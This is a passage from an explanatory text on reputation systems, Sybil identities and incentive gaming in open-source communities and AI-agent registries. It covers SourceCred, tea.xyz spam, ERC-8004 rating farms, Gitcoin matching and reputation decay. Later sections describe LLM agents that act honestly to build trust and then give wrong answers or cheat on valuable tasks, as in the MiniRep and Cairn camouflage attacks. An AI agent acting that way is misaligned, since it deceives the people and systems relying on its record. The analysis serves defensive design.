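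SourceCred also planned a feature called boosting. Members would permanently spend Grain on a contribution to raise its weight and receive some of its Cred in return. That might help a community find neglected work, but it would also let members buy reputation, which the rest of the design prevents.

#### What happened when communities used it

SourceCred began paying its own contributors in 2019. Its founder later told another cryptocurrency community, which was considering adopting the system, that SourceCred had distributed some $700,000 in about a year without serious gaming. Payments started at $500 in the first week, and the community raised them to $25,000 a week over many months as it gained confidence. The founder also reported that MakerDAO, the community behind a cryptocurrency lending system, had paid out about $20,000 in a trial without trouble. MakerDAO's members had worried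 about new accounts voting in groups, so SourceCred began to consider how much the forum trusted each user.

This is useful evidence, because $25,000 a week is enough to tempt people. But its source was recommending the system, and it covers only gaming that somebody noticed. The founder also credited PageRank with some natural resistance to Sybil identities. The farm calculation suggests more of the resistance came from controlling whose likes counted, and from members who knew one another and could read the public scores.

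LaLonde and Benton give a less favorable account in *PIG*. Both were major contributors to SourceCred and to MetaGame, another community that used it. By their count, several communities had paid out a total of more than $2 million by 2022. They found that people reliably became more active when Cred earned them tokens, and they consider the scores useful overall. But communities often became frustrated after the early excitement. On forums and in chat, where almost anything can count as a contribution, the system could reward and amplify what they call "problematic social dynamics." Some contributions got more Cred than most members thought they deserved.

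These statements are compatible because the founder was asked about gaming, while LaLonde and Benton describe a proxy that rewarded attention along with useful work. A member who chats all day with popular people can collect a lot of Cred without using fake accounts, even if neither the member nor the people who like the posts are trying to cheat.

The weights were supposed to solve this problem, but many communities struggled to adjust them. According to LaLonde and Benton, some lacked the technical knowledge, some couldn't get the results they wanted whatever they tried, and others couldn't agree on a change. The example of B and C shows why agreement is hard. Raising the weight of reports from 1 to 2 cuts the Cred B gets from the search function by a quarter, so B has a reason to object even if the new weight is fairer. Members will probably care more about such changes when more money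 depends on the scores.

SourceCred lost its funding and could no longer pay its developers, though some communities kept using it. LaLonde and Benton suggest limiting it to more structured work, such as code, and giving communities fewer settings to adjust. They also suggest using Cred to set the starting trust for a system such as EigenTrust. Designers would then not have to pick trusted members by hand, but anyone who had farmed Cred would start with the power to pass trust to others.

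### tea.xyz: packages that depend on one another

The tea protocol (tea.xyz) offers developers of open-source software tokens for packages that other software relies on. The maintainers' library would be one such package. A package's dependencies are the other packages it needs in order to work. If thousands of packages depend on B's search function, it is probably useful. A dependency is usually better evidence of usefulness than a like, because a developer who uses a bad package suffers the consequences.

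This holds only while developers add dependencies because they need them. On npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, anyone can publish a package and list others as its dependencies. Once dependencies earn tokens, a developer can collect them by publishing empty packages that depend on one another.

In April 2024, the security company Sonatype reported about 15,000 such packages on npm. By November 12, 2025, researchers at Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, had found ten times as many (*Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*, 2025). The packages contained little or no original code. Many included a file named tea.yaml, which linked them to a cryptocurrency wallet for receiving rewards. The researchers also found circular chains of dependencies, in which each package relied on the next and the last relied on the first.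 This is the same structure as the fake-page farm, with packages in place of pages. If tea had given every package an equal base share and used the PageRank formula, each empty package that exchanged links with a target would have raised the target's score by about 3 base shares.

#### The dispute over the word "worm"

AWS described the campaign as "self-replicating", and some news coverage called it a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. Burckhardt (2025) objected to this in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*. Burckhardt works at Socket, a security company that had followed the spam for nearly two years.

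The packages did contain a script that ran in an endless loop, inventing random names and publishing new packages under them, but it ran only if somebody started it by hand. Installing one of the packages also installed the others it depended on, which made them appear to spread, but npm does this with every package. Even if the script had started during installation, it would have crashed because it needed a file that wasn't there. Burckhardt traced the packages to about a dozen accounts created for the purpose, an average of more than 10,000 packages each. He found no sign that the script had taken over anyone else's account.

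Burckhardt's explanation is more convincing because it follows what the code does. It also leads to a different remedy. Stopping a worm requires protecting the computers it could infect. Here, a few people were running a publishing script because they expected tokens for it, so the remedy is to stop paying for what the script produces.

#### Who paid for the spam

OpenSSF, an open-source security group, labeled the packages as malicious within an average of 30 minutes of each report, and npm's operators removed them. Neither AWS nor Burckhardt estimates how much the spammers earned, so it isn't clear that the loop made a profit, though the spammers may have hoped it would. Publishing cost them very little, and the registry paid for storage and bandwidth. The spam packages also made real malware harder to spot.

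Removing packages doesn't change the incentive, as the growth between 2024 and 2025 suggests. A better defense would let credit start only from software with a record of real use. If the 150,000 packages had no links from such software, they would receive nothing, however many times they linked to one another. But farms could then pay developers of real software to link to them, and a single unnecessary dependency could be enough to bring in credit. A new package that nobody has used yet would also start at zero, regardless of its quality.

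## Fake and replaced identities

An agent, C, can use extra accounts in two ways. It can open ten at once and have nine of them praise the tenth. It can also cheat under one name until its record is bad, then drop the name and return as a newcomer, which researchers call whitewashing. If C's score has fallen to −20 and new accounts start at 0, C gains 20 points by leaving and rejoining.

Allowing only one account at a time would stop C from praising itself but not from whitewashing. To stop both, the collective has to know that whoever opens an account has never had one before.

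### Why accounts are hard to count

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer can tell whether two others are separate machines if it knows them only through their messages. Without a trusted authority, it has to set them a task that one machine couldn't do twice in the time allowed. For example, the library could send each applicant a different random number and ask for digits to add to it so that the hash of the result ends in twenty zeros. A hash is a scrambled version of a piece of data. Nobody can predict it without computing it, so applicants can find the digits only by trial and error, while the library can check an answer with a single calculation.

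The test has to be easy enough for the slowest honest applicant to pass. If B can pass it once on an old laptop, C can use a server 50 times as fast to pass it under 50 names in the same time. All applicants also have to take the test at the same moment. Otherwise C can pass under one name today and another tomorrow, without limit.

Existing members could instead vouch for newcomers. Suppose the library accepts anyone whom three members vouch for. Once C controls three accepted accounts, C can use them to vouch for any number of others. If 30 honest members test applicants at different times, C can also use one slow machine to pass three members' tests under one name, three others' under a second name, and so on, ending up with ten accounts.

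Douceur concludes that large systems can't rule out Sybil identities without a central authority, because they can't give all participants equal machines and test every participant at once. The authority would still need a way to make sure that each applicant gets only one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur doesn't offer a method.

But a collective doesn't need certainty if a fake account costs more than it earns. When five maintainers split 100 credits equally each week, adding one fake account raises C's income from 20 credits a week to 33. A one-time fee of 50 credits would pay for itself within four weeks, so the price has to exceed what an account can earn over its lifetime.

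### What cheap new names cost a group

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how whitewashing affects the members who don't do it. In its model, members meet in random pairs each round, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the members. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

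If names were permanent, members could cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous round. A cheater would gain 1 point, then lose 2 in the next round. If members can change names for free, a cheater can return as a newcomer and lose nothing. The group could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single offense, but then one typing mistake would end all cooperation.

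Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer always cooperates, but an established member who meets one cheats with probability $q$. Suppose an established member cheats when it should cooperate, gains 1 point and returns under a new name. It is still in the group next round with probability $1-\alpha$. If it then meets an established member who collects dues, it gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If it meets another newcomer, it loses the 1 point of dues that it could have collected itself. About a fraction $\alpha$ of members are newcomers, so cheating doesn't pay if

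$$(1-\alpha)\,q\,\bigl[2(1-\alpha)+\alpha\bigr] \ge 1, \quad\text{or}\quad q \ge \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}.$$

If a tenth of the members leave each round, established members have to cheat newcomers about 58 percent of the time. The average payoff per round is then

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha} \approx 0.947,$$

compared with 1 under full cooperation. A newcomer expects slightly less than nothing from the first round. It recovers about half of the loss later by collecting dues from others, and over an average stay of ten rounds it ends up about half a point short.

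Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where members occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than one that imposes dues on newcomers, even though this punishes people who have done nothing wrong. Established members have to earn more than newcomers, or they would have no reason to keep their names. Waiving dues after any round in which nobody cheated would help little. If 1,000 members each have a 1 percent chance of a slip, fewer than one round in 20,000 would qualify.

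The proof also implies that starting newcomers on small jobs is worse for the group than charging them dues. An established member gains some of what a newcomer loses in dues, whereas restricting newcomers to small jobs leaves useful work undone. This conclusion depends on all members being equally able. In the library, small jobs also show whether a newcomer can program, which the model leaves out.

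#### Entry fees and permanent names

A fee for each new name can replace the dues. Newcomers then get full cooperation from the start, and a cheat must pay again to return. But one fee may not suit both wealthy and poor members. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a tenth of the members leave each round, and wealthy members feel the loss of a credit only a hundredth as much as poor ones. To outweigh the 1 point gained by cheating, the fee $F$ must satisfy $0.9 \times 0.01F \ge 1$ for a wealthy member, so it must be at least about 111 credits. A poor member expects only 10 points from an average stay and won't join at that price. A fee of 1.2 credits would keep poor members honest but wouldn't deter wealthy ones from cheating.

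The group could divide the fees among its members. Those who stayed for an average time would get their money back, but someone who only wanted to look around for a week wouldn't.

Friedman and Resnick prefer names that nobody can replace, with an intermediary issuing each person only one per community. Members can still use ordinary disposable names, but the others refuse to cooperate with anyone who does. Cheats can no longer pose as newcomers, so newcomers don't have to accept worse treatment at first, and everyone cooperates except by mistake. The others punish a mistake for only one round.

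The intermediary doesn't have to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to sealing a letter in an envelope with carbon paper. The applicant writes the new name on the letter and signs the outside of the envelope. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper transfers the intermediary's signature to the letter. Encryption can do the same electronically. The scheme can't stop C from persuading a friend to apply and hand over the name, and it still needs a reliable way to recognize people.

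### Ratings of AI agents under ERC-8004

ERC-8004 shows what happens when accounts are nearly free and newcomers pay no dues. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard so that AI agents from different organizations could find and assess one another without having dealt before. It provides for public registries of agents, feedback about them and independent checks on their work.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every entry in the first two registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from their launch in early 2026 to May 13. They found no working registry of independent checks. The three blockchains listed 173,473 agents, but only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file that named at least one service.

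Any account can rate any agent that it doesn't own or operate. A rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and it can link to a file with more details. The file may contain proof that the reviewer paid the agent, but the registry neither requires nor checks this. Anyone can ask the registry for an agent's average rating from a chosen list of reviewers. The standard warns that an average over all reviewers is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and it leaves users or outside services to decide which reviewers to trust.

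The labels have no fixed scale, and a rating can be almost any number. One agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. A cap of 100 would prevent that but leave averages easy to raise. An agent with $n$ ratings and an average of $m$ needs

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n(\tau - m)}{100 - \tau} \right\rceil$$

ratings of 100 to reach a target of $\tau$, where the brackets mean rounding up. With four ratings that average 85, it takes two more to reach 90. Among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed only one. The median cost of submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

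Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating. Faking a rating is cheap by comparison, but the study didn't measure whether higher scores brought in customers, so it doesn't show that faking ratings is profitable.

#### Who the reviewers were

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
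| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by looking at where each account got its first money. Somebody has to send a new account some of the blockchain's currency so it can pay fees. If two reviewers' first payments came from the same account, directly or through a chain of first payments, the method puts them in one group. It also links accounts across the three blockchains. It ignores first payments from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that many unrelated people may use.

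A shared source of money doesn't prove a shared owner. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may both receive it from the exchange's account. A company that pays its customers' first fees would also be a shared source for all of them. Xiong and colleagues exclude only funders that are smart contracts and give no error rate, so their statement that the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior" is stronger than this method alone can support.

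The behavior of some groups is better evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings there. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, 80 accounts funded through one smart contract each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction. It is hard to believe these were independent customers. The funding test can also produce false negatives. It would normally miss the group on Base because it ignores smart contracts.

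Coordinated ratings don't always come from owners praising their own agents. Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings and looked at how scores changed for agents that still had others. On Ethereum, the median agent's score fell by 11 points, as expected if owners had been inflating their agents' scores. On BNB Smart Chain it rose by 9 points, and on Base it hardly changed. An automated service that rated thousands of agents from many accounts could produce such a pattern without trying to help any of them. Someone choosing an agent would still be misled, because what look like many opinions come from one source.

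#### What the study recommends

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an agent is active, so that registries can hide empty entries. Each label should have a fixed unit and range. They would replace the average rating with a median or similar measure and limit how much one reviewer can affect it, since one account on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Each rating should refer to a payment or task that others can verify, and influencing a score should cost more when more money depends on it. The registry should also group reviewers by funding or verified identity, cap each group's influence, and bar an owner's group from rating the owner's agent.

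Nobody has yet tested these proposals together. The last would stop careless attackers, but one who knew the rule could fund each account from a different source. The rule would also give thousands of strangers who used the same exchange the combined influence of a single reviewer. The registry could avoid this by making an exception for exchanges, but attackers could then use that exception.

### What each defense makes expensive

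| Defense | Cost of another identity | What changing names costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Money locked up while the account is open | The stake, if others catch the cheat in time | Someone has to prove the cheating |
| Proof of payment | Only fees, if the payment returns to its owner | The record of past purchases | Agents can pay themselves |
| Proof of personhood | Another person's help | The only name that person can get | People can lend or sell their names |
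| Invitation | A favor from a member, or part of the member's standing | Finding a new sponsor | A few insiders can admit many fakes |
| Weighting by the rater's own record | Time and work to build a record | The whole record | Agents can buy old accounts |

Stakes make it expensive to run many accounts. With a stake of 60 credits per account, C would have to lock up 600 credits for ten accounts. But C gets it all back if nobody can prove that the accounts cheated. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion thread argues that a light stake is too weak for most uses without a way to verify work and settle disputes.

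Personhood checks directly limit how many accounts each person can have. Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed "pseudonym parties", gatherings where each attendee gets one online identity that doesn't reveal their name. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two, which meets Douceur's condition that tests run simultaneously. But a person may have good reasons to run several AI agents, so a registry of agents should limit the combined influence of each owner's agents rather than their number.

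Invitations are easy to run in a small collective, where the inviting member may know the newcomer. The number of invitations needs a limit because, by Douceur's argument, a few dishonest members can otherwise vouch for any number of fake identities. If members also lose standing when someone they invited cheats, they will be more careful but also more hesitant to invite strangers.

Weighting ratings by the rater's own record, as EigenTrust does, makes self-praise and whitewashing less useful. But it also gives little weight to ratings from the newest members, who may be the first to notice confusing documentation.

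#### When the payment comes back

Proof of payment sounds more demanding than it is. Suppose C owns an agent that sells code reviews and a second account that poses as a customer. The customer pays the agent 10 credits and gives it a perfect rating. Both accounts belong to C, so C still has the 10 credits. If the price is $P$, the platform keeps a share $c$ of each sale and the blockchain charges a fee $f$, the fake purchase costs C only

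$$cP + f.$$

If the platform takes none of the payment, C pays only the fee. C can then send the 10 credits back to the customer account and buy another review. After 100 purchases, the record shows 1,000 credits of sales, though C never had more than 10 at risk. Xiong and colleagues suggest weighting ratings by payment volume as one option, but this would give C's fake customer as much influence as someone who had really spent 1,000 credits.

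A platform that kept 5 percent of each sale would raise the cost of those 100 purchases to 50 credits plus fees. But honest sellers would pay the same 5 percent, and C might consider 50 credits a fair price for advertising. The check is more useful against false complaints. To complain about D's service with a valid proof, C would have to pay D, who would keep the money.

Some of the proofs of payment in the registries may not reflect any actual payment. On Base, 770 ratings included a purported proof, and 92.6 percent of these came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. Verifying that the money reached the agent would catch invented proofs, but not payments that C makes to itself. AgentValve's limit on losses holds even then because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, payments among an attacker's own accounts don't add to the trust that honest agents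 have extended.

### Splitting a donation on Gitcoin

Extra identities can also bring in money without any ratings. In 2018, Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding, a way to divide a pool of money among public projects according to what people donate to them. It favors projects with many supporters over projects with a few rich ones. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, began using it in 2019. If donor $i$ gives a project $c_i$ credits, the project receives those donations plus a match of

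$$\Bigl(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Bigr)^2 - \sum_i c_i.$$

If C donates 100 credits from one account, the match is $(\sqrt{100})^2 - 100 = 0$. If C splits the same donation among 25 accounts that give 4 credits each, the match is $(25 \times 2)^2 - 100 = 2{,}400$. Splitting also raised B's share under the Shapley value, but the total there was fixed, whereas here the match required by the formula grows with each added account.

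The pool is limited, so the platform scales the matches down to fit. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 credits and B's project has 25 real donors who give 4 credits each. If C donates 100 credits to its own project from one account, B's project gets the whole pool. If C splits the 100 credits evenly among 25 accounts, each project gets 500. C's donations come back to C, like the payments for fake reviews, so C gains 500 credits, less the cost of opening the accounts.

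#### Changing the formula

In 2019, Buterin suggested a discount for donors who support the same projects, and Gitcoin adopted a version of it. The discount is possible because the match is a sum over pairs of donors. Each pair adds $2\sqrt{c_i c_j}$, which is 8 credits if both give 4, and 25 donors make 300 pairs. Buterin's proposal multiplies each pair's amount by

$$\frac{M}{M + \sum_p \sqrt{c_i^p c_j^p}},$$

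where $c_i^p$ is what donor $i$ gives to project $p$, and $M$ is a constant that the platform chooses. The more two donors' choices overlap, the less they add.

Suppose $M = 4$, and C uses its 25 accounts to give 4 credits each to five of its own projects. Without the discount, C's projects would have matches totaling 12,000 credits, compared with 2,400 for B's, and C would get 833 of the 1,000 credits in the pool. With the discount, each pair of B's donors supports only one project together, so B keeps half of its match, or 1,200 credits. Each pair of C's accounts supports five projects together, so C keeps only a sixth of its match, or 2,000 credits. C's share of the pool falls to 625 credits.

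No pair of accounts can now add more than $2M$, or 8 credits, to C's match, however much C donates or how many projects it donates to. But C can still open more accounts. With 50 accounts instead of 25, C has 1,225 pairs instead of 300, and the upper limit on its match rises from 2,400 to 9,800 credits. If C uses each account for only one project, the accounts look just like B's donors and get the same discount. The platform therefore still needs to check identities.

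Gitcoin later introduced Passport, which collects evidence that an account belongs to a real person, such as links to established accounts elsewhere. Gitcoin has also used software and human reviewers to identify suspected Sybil donors. The number of flagged accounts doesn't measure stolen money, because it may include genuine donors and leaves out undetected fakes.

Another change to the formula, connection-oriented cluster matching, compares groups of donors instead of pairs. A project gets a smaller match if its donors mostly support the same other projects, and a larger one if they come from groups that otherwise have little in common. This makes it harder for C to profit from accounts that all behave alike. But real users of the maintainers' library may all donate to the same few packages because they rely on them, and their donations would then earn a smaller match too.

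## Reputation that leads to more reputation

An agent can build a large lead in reputation with one account and no false ratings. Suppose B and C are equally good programmers, but B happened to get more tasks in the first month. If the library gives tasks to members with good records, B's lead brings B more tasks, and each completed task adds to the lead. B does useful work for every point, so this isn't an incentive loop. But C sits idle, and the library may never find out how good C is.

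### How a small lead grows

The outcome depends on how strongly reputation affects who gets the next task. Let $r_i$ be agent $i$'s reputation, and suppose agent $i$ gets the next task with probability

$$P_i = \frac{r_i^{\,a}}{\sum_j r_j^{\,a}}.$$

Each completed task adds 1 point to an agent's score, and an agent's chance of being chosen for the next task is proportional to its score raised to the power $a$. If $a = 0$, every agent has the same chance. If $a = 1$, an agent's chance equals its share of all points. If $a = 2$, an agent with twice as many points as another has four times the chance. Always choosing the agent with the highest score is like using a very large $a$.

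Suppose B has 60 points and C has 40. The table shows B's share of the points as the two agents complete more work, if each gets exactly its expected number of tasks.

| Exponent $a$ | B's chance of the next task | B's share at 1,000 points in total | B's share at 10,000 points in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 89% | 99% |

With an exponent below 1, B's chance of getting the next task is lower than B's current share, so the shares even out. At 1, the two are equal, and nothing reduces the lead. Above 1, B's chance is higher than B's share, so the lead keeps growing. In the last row, C never gets past 120 points, no matter how much work the library assigns.

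Luck also matters, especially at the start. If B and C begin with 1 point each and $a = 1$, B's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Half the time, one of these two equally good agents ends up with more than three quarters of the work. If they begin with 100 points each, B's share ends up between 43 and 57 percent about 95 percent of the time. A higher starting score reduces the effect of early luck, but it also makes whitewashing more attractive.

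Designers may choose an exponent without realizing it. If a website sorts agents by score and customers look only at the first few names, the effect is like that of a large $a$.

### Building a record in order to cheat

A good record also gives an agent access to more valuable work, where it can gain more by cheating. D could make honest small repairs for months until the others let it change the code that handles payments, then add a back door for someone who has offered a bribe. *MiniRep* (2026), which deals with debates among language models, describes a similar attack in which an agent answers honestly until its answers carry extra weight, then submits a wrong one. In a debate of ten agents, three attackers can outvote the other seven if each has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest agent.

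Let $g$ be what D gains by cheating on the valuable task, and $p$ the chance that the others find out and stop trusting D's record. Let $W$ be the future income that the record would have brought D. Let $K$ be the cost of building an equally good record under a new name, including income that D misses in the meantime. If D keeps the gain even when caught, D can then either give up the future income or rebuild the record, whichever costs less. Cheating therefore pays if

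$$g > p \cdot \min(W, K).$$

Suppose D's record is worth 100 credits in future income, a new one would cost 10 credits to build, and the chance of detection is 50 percent. Any bribe above 5 credits is then worth taking. If D couldn't get a new name, the bribe would have to exceed 50 credits. But $W$ is close to zero for an agent that is about to leave the library, so even a long record gives it little reason to stay honest.

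Cheating can be profitable even if the other agents always find out. D spends $K$ credits building a good record, gains $g$ credits by cheating, then starts again under a new name. D's profit is $g - K$ credits per round, so this is an incentive loop whenever $g$ is larger than $K$.

The attack takes the least work when small tasks add as much to a record as large ones. The library could award points according to the value of the work, so that ten spelling corrections don't qualify anyone to edit the payment code. The closer checks suggested for new reviewers would also have to resume each time D moves up to more valuable tasks.

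### Letting old reputation fade

Many systems reduce old scores over time so that agents can't live off work they did years ago. Suppose each agent keeps 90 percent of its score from one week to the next and adds the points it earns that week. For an agent that earns 10 points a week,

$$R_{t+1} = 0.9\,R_t + 10.$$

The score levels off when the weekly loss equals the weekly gain, which happens at $10/0.1 = 100$ points. A newcomer who starts at zero has 52 points after seven weeks and 90 after 22. If an agent stops working, its score halves every

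$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.9} \approx 6.6 \text{ weeks}.$$

Decay penalizes absence. If B has 100 points and takes eight weeks off to care for a sick relative, B comes back to 43 points and needs another 17 weeks to reach 90. Decay also favors steady work over occasional large jobs. Suppose E does one job a year worth 520 points, while B earns 10 points every week. Their average scores over the year are the same, but E's score drops below 100 after 16 weeks and below 10 after 38. If the library votes on its budget in the last month of the year, E has almost no say. E would do better to hold back finished work and submit it in weekly pieces, and an agent with nothing to submit has a reason to earn points with trivial changes.

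Decay also gives established agents less to lose by cheating. If B and a newcomer do equal amounts of work, B's lead shrinks by 10 percent a week whether or not B cheats. If income rises in proportion to the score, the total extra income B can expect from its lead is about ten times the extra income from the first week.

Decay doesn't stop reputation from compounding. Cutting every score by 10 percent leaves their ratios unchanged, so each agent's chance of getting the next task doesn't change. When $a = 1$, decay makes the long-run outcome worse. Without decay, points accumulate, so each new task changes the shares less and they eventually settle. Decay keeps recent tasks a large part of every score, so the shares keep drifting until one agent has all the reputation.

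#### Colony

Colony is a system for running organizations, called colonies, on a blockchain. Its documentation page *Reputation* explains that members need both reputation and tokens to vote, but their voting power depends on their reputation, not on how many tokens they hold. Members can't transfer reputation. They usually earn it when the colony pays them in its own token, and they can also gain or lose it through disputes. The founder can give the first members a starting score, which Colony describes as representing the trust that already exists within the team.

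Reputation in Colony halves every 600,000 blocks, or about 3.5 months. Members therefore keep 95.5 percent of their reputation each week, so a member who earns 10 points a week levels off at about 224 points instead of 100. Because the rule counts blocks, the half-life depends on the speed of the blockchain. The documentation's figures imply a block every 15 seconds. At one block every 5 seconds, reputation would halve in about five weeks.

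Colony intends reputation decay to encourage steady contributions and keep power with recent contributors. It may do both, but members earn reputation from payments, whether or not they contributed. According to the documentation, some colonies may send members tokens "just for asking nicely," and those tokens would also bring reputation.

This link between pay and votes can create a loop. Suppose D and E hold 600 of a colony's 1,000 reputation points and approve a payment of 100 tokens to themselves for work of no value. If each token earns them a point, they now hold 700 of 1,100 points, or 64 percent, and can approve the next payment more easily. Decay doesn't reduce their share, because everyone's points decay at the same rate. Members can raise a dispute, but voting on disputes also depends on reputation.

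### Limiting the advantage of a high score

Paying people without adding to their reputation would break this loop. Colony allows this because payments in stablecoins, which are tokens whose value follows that of an ordinary currency, earn no reputation. A colony could pay for routine work in stablecoins and award reputation separately, though someone would still have to decide who deserves it.

Linking reputation and pay isn't always a mistake. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents on a grid play games in which each could gain by exploiting its neighbors. The neighbors rated each agent, and part of its reward depended on its average rating. With half of the reward tied to reputation, an agent that earned 10 points in the games and had a reputation of 0.6 out of 1 would receive $5 + 0.6 \times 5 = 8$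 points. The agents learned to cooperate more. They were simple learning programs that repeatedly met the same neighbors, so the result is weak evidence about a system where strangers can buy ratings.

A cap on reputation limits an agent's lead directly. If no score counted for more than 100 points, B with 894 and C with 106 would have equal chances of getting the next task. But capped scores would no longer distinguish good agents from excellent ones, and B could open a second account after reaching the cap. Capping each agent's share of tasks instead would preserve that distinction, but B could still get around the cap with a second account.

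Separate scores for different kinds of work make it harder for an agent to build a record on easy tasks and misuse it on valuable ones. *Design Considerations for Decentralized Reputation Systems* (2017) recommends that every system define the context to which a reputation applies. Colony does this with teams. Reputation that a member earns in a team also counts in the colony as a whole, but not in other teams on the same level. D's record in documentation would give D no say in the payments team, though it would still add to D's votes on matters that concern everyone. But with more scores, each one is based on fewer ratings.

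The library can also assign some tasks regardless of agents' scores, which researchers call exploration. In the earlier case where $a = 2$, C's share was heading toward zero. If the library assigns a fifth of all tasks at random, C's share levels off at about 11 percent. That gives C a chance to show good work, but some of the randomly assigned tasks will go to agents who do them badly, so the library should choose tasks where mistakes are easy to repair.

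#### Adjusting for short records

A newcomer with one perfect rating has a higher average than an agent with a hundred good ones, but there is much less evidence behind it. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, correct for this in Cairn, a public system where AI agents look up the reputation of a tool, website or other agent before using it and submit a rating afterward. Cairn's score combines the average rating $\mu$, which already includes two imaginary starting ratings of 0 and 1, with a neutral value of one half:

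$$\text{score} = c\,\mu + (1-c)\,\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{n}{n+3}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of real ratings, with old ones counting less. After one perfect rating, $\mu$ is 2/3 and the confidence $c$ is 1/4, so the score is only 0.54. A hundred fresh ratings that average 0.95 give a score of 0.93. A single terrible rating lowers a newcomer's score only to 0.46. Cairn reports the confidence along with the score, so a user can tell an unknown tool from a mediocre one.

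The adjustment is sensible, but it gives agents with long records a further advantage. Cairn's rapid decay, which halves a rating's weight in three days, adds to this. Under the formula, a flawless tool that receives one rating a day never scores above about 0.72, while an equally flawless tool with ten ratings a day reaches 0.95. A user who chooses by score alone will send still more traffic to the second tool, even though it is only better known.

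### Experiments with language-model agents

#### RepuNet

Reputation can also compound usefully if cooperative agents attract partners who cooperate in return. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* with RepuNet, a system in which language models describe one another's reputations in words and score them from −1 to 1. Each agent also writes a description of how others see it, and can pass on gossip and decide whom to stay in contact with.

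In one experiment, 20 agents run by GPT-4o mini chose whether to join an energy-saving program that was inconvenient for each member but good for the group. In the other, an investor gave money to a trustee, who doubled it and could either share it as agreed or keep too much. The first experiment had five runs of 200 rounds, and the second had five runs of 100. The table shows averages over the final five rounds.

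| Version | Joined the program | Successful investments |
|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 19% | 17% |

The differences are large, and most of the effect comes from reputation rather than gossip. With RepuNet, agents with good reputations formed close groups and cut off those who had exploited others. The same compounding left C without work, but here it excluded agents for what they had done rather than for bad luck.

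Why the agents behaved better is less clear. They may have feared losing partners, or writing about their own reputation may have reminded them to act well. The experiment removed both kinds of reputation together, so it can't separate these explanations. Ren and colleagues gave some agents selfish personalities, but didn't test agents that built a good reputation in order to misuse it. Gossip might not have helped much against them, because 90 percent of it was positive.

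#### Cairn

Chard and colleagues tested dishonest agents in a simulation. Some always gave wrong answers, some gave every other agent the lowest rating, and some formed groups that praised their own members and criticized everyone else. Another type, called camouflage, answered correctly at first and then always wrongly. The researchers ran each test 100 times.

Cairn detected 95 percent of the camouflaged agents within the simulated period, and the rest when the simulation ran longer. But when agents chose partners with probability proportional to their scores, a detected agent could recover. Few agents used it, its bad ratings faded, and its score rose toward neutral. Others then tried it again, got wrong answers and lowered its score, so the fading of old ratings gave it repeated chances to do harm. The simulation tested whether Cairn detects camouflaged agents, but it had no especially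 valuable tasks for an agent to save its cheating for, so it did not test whether that strategy benefits the agent.

The simulation offers some evidence for exploration. Chard and colleagues measured detection with F1, a score that reaches 1 when a system finds all the liars and accuses nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favored partners with high scores. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners above a fixed score and confidence, because hardly anyone tried the liars and rated them. The strict rule didn't necessarily serve users worst, since a liar that gets no work does no damage, and random choice finds the liars by sending users to them. The strict rule's main harm is that an honest agent with a poor early record can't recover.

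Cairn worked well only while most raters were honest. As agents that gave everyone the lowest rating approached half the population, the system began to label nearly all honest agents as bad. Limiting the effect of each rating doesn't help much if one owner can open enough accounts to form a majority.

Chard and colleagues also had a language model rate comments by 5,000 Moltbook agents and found almost no correlation between these ratings and karma ($r = 0.02$).

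#### DART

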